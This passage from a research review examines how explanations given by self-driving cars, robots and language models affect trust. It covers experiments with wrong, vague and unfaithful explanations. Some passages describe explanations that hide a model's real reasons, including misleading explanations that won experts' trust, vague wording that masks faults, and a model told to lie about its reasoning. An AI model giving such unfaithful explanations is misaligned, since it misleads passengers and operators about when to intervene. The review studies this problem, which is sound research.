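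The effect of timing is less certain because each condition used different events, some of which may have been more alarming than others. The early explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones covered a stopped police car, a truck that had stopped abruptly and an obstruction on the route. Still, earlier studies reviewed by Du and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which explanations before an action tended to improve attitudes to the car. In the one study where the car asked people to take over and then explained why, they felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

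Current driving models may not be able to explain a manoeuvre seven seconds in advance. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so its text could not describe a manoeuvre that far away unless the route already required it. An early explanation is also no more likely to be faithful, because the software can select braking and then generate a rationalisation before the car slows down.

These experiments do not directly compare text, speech and highlighted images. Koo and colleagues used only speech, as did Du and colleagues. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that speech can increase trust and make a car seem more human, and that the best form of explanation depends partly on what else the passenger is doing. For example, a passenger reading a book would miss a sentence or a highlight on a screen.

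*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of visual displays that showed how uncertain a car was. In one, an animated heartbeat helped operators adjust their trust. In the other, a display at the edge of operators' vision reduced their workload and improved their performance when they took over. Neither display explained why the car acted as it did, so people may not need that explanation to know when to intervene.

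### Wrong explanations for the same driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of visibly wrong explanations. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each participant watched nine scenes three times, with identical driving but different explanations, given simultaneously as dashboard text and speech.

When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second explanation gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. The third also got the action wrong, with "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The ratings in the table run from 0 to 10, and the second row gives the share of responses in which people preferred relying on the car to taking control.

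| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone halved satisfaction and lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, even though the driving had not changed. When the explanation described the wrong action, confidence was another 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused a crash.

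The repeated videos probably made the errors unusually easy to notice. The damage may also have been temporary, since participants' general trust in automated vehicles was much the same before and after the experiment, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. Every version included an explanation, so the study cannot show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

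Kaufman and colleagues varied whether the explanation fitted the scene, so they tested grounding rather than faithfulness. If a car braked because it mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, an explanation that mentioned a cyclist would be faithful, but passengers would rate it lower. Training a text generator on such ratings would therefore carry the risk that Gomes and colleagues illustrated with the example of a car that stops in the rain.

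### Vague wording that hides mistakes

Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 people three rides of about four to five minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. A separate decision tree predicted the car's action and produced explanations, with fixed rules as a fallback. The researchers then edited these explanations, which passengers heard as speech.

On one ride, the explanations were vague, with "road users" for pedestrians, "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van, and "traffic sign" for a red light. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, with 1 of 22 wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving. Passengers gave ratings on a seven-point scale and could press a button during the ride if they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

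| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the others. The wish to take over differed significantly only between that ride and the one with vague explanations. Average feelings of safety were almost the same with vague explanations as with specific explanations that had one mistake, and the difference was not significant, although the paper's abstract associates vague explanations with feeling less safe.

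A developer who wanted calm passengers could therefore replace "cyclist" with "vehicle" in the explanations instead of improving the system that confuses cyclists with pedestrians. Passengers might be more comfortable, but an operator or engineer would lose evidence of the fault. Errors as frequent as those on the third ride are plausible, since people rejected a third of Alpamayo 1.5's texts in a deliberately varied set of scenes.

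### Text from language models

*What's Happening* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to answer passengers' questions about a car's actions. It reports that the system increased trust by more than 30% in ordinary environments. This increase is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured these two cases separately, using difficult science and mathematics problems instead of driving. Participants had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. The five groups, of 25 people each, received different explanations. The table's figures for wrong answers were calculated from the published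 accuracy scores.

| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 12 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Traces and one-sided arguments led people to accept about 15 percentage points more of the right answers, but only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong ones. Each percentage has a sampling error of about five points, so the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. Traces helped people distinguish right from wrong answers as much as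 two-sided arguments did.

The two kinds of explanation had different drawbacks, however. People who read traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while those who read two-sided arguments rejected more of the wrong ones. Two-sided arguments may therefore be preferable for someone supervising a robot, because accepting a dangerous action is usually worse than questioning a safe one. An operator approving a robot arm's plan might have time to read such an argument, but nobody would in the second before a car brakes.

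Like these participants, some robot users cannot check an explanation themselves. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a user study of a robotic guide dog whose explanations come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model receives either obstacle information alone or obstacle information plus turns and other route details, and participants rate the explanations and their trust in the robot. A blind user may be unable to tell that a "cyclist" is really a pedestrian, so visible errors like those that reduced trust in the videos by Kaufman and colleagues could go unnoticed.

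### Experiments that vary faithfulness itself

None of the driving and robot studies above compared equally plausible explanations that differed in whether the stated reason had caused the action. Studies of other AI systems have come closer.

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged the same model from different explanations. Some misleading explanations led experts to trust the model, although those shown its internal workings found it untrustworthy. The experts' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A developer could therefore have won their trust by omitting those features from the explanation while the model still used them.

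In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness and plausibility separately. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors images of butterflies and chest X-rays, with highlights that supposedly explained a classifier's decision. Each highlight covered either a sensible region or an irrelevant one, and came with a very high or very low faithfulness score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. The score represented how often a simplified model based on the explanation would match the classifier on slightly altered images. The researchers made up both the highlights and the scores. Participants had to recommend or reject each classifier.

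People who did not know the subject tended to follow the faithfulness score, though not all of these results were statistically significant. People who knew it tended to trust the classifier when the highlight matched their own knowledge, even if the score was low. Most passengers know enough about driving to have their own idea of why a car should brake, so they may behave more like the experts. If so, showing a score beside the explanation might do little to counter a convincing but wrong reason, although without one passengers could judge the explanation only by its plausibility.

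Comparing explanations can help people judge which ones to trust. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), when people ranked a language model's responses, they trusted a response less if the model had been told to lie about its reasoning. But Palod and colleagues report that people in the same study trusted honest and dishonest explanations equally when they saw them one at a time, as a passenger normally would. The study also relied on the model's instructions to classify explanations as honest or dishonest, and did not verify which were faithful.

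These findings support the expectation that an unfaithful explanation can increase trust. Ehsan and colleagues' comparison of robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently suggests that it can also make people like a robot more. Researchers could separate the effect of faithfulness from that of good performance by adapting the design in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), which combines text classifiers of high, medium and low accuracy with faithful explanations, unfaithful explanations or none, making nine conditions.

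### Testing prediction and intervention

Trust ratings do not measure whether someone has learned how a robot behaves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a more direct test for language models. Participants see a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and guess how the model will answer the follow-up. They then see an explanation and guess again. They have to predict the model's answer even if they think it is wrong.

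A driving version of the experiment could show participants a car braking at a red light while a pedestrian crosses. One group would read that the car braked for the pedestrian, and another that it braked for the light. Both groups would then predict what the car would do if the pedestrian appeared at a green light. If the car had braked only for the red light, the first group should make more wrong predictions, although both explanations fit the original scene. Researchers would first have to establish the real cause by altering the images and checking whether the car still brakes.

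Intervention is harder to study because it requires a car that sometimes fails. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 206 people saw images of driving situations, with either more or less information from the car, and could choose to take over. This measures how willing people are to intervene, but judging whether their choices are right requires knowing what the car would have done next. In the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues and Omeiza and colleagues, the car always drove correctly. Wrong explanations could make people want to take over needlessly, but these two sets of experiments could not test whether a convincing explanation would stop someone from taking over when they should.

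A suitable experiment would include safe and dangerous manoeuvres and calculate

*S* = *P*(take over | dangerous) − *P*(take over | safe)

A person who takes over in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones scores 0.6. If a plausible but unfaithful explanation made the same person take over in only 50% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, the score would fall to 0.4. They would trust the car more and interrupt it less often, but they would miss half of the dangerous manoeuvres instead of a fifth.
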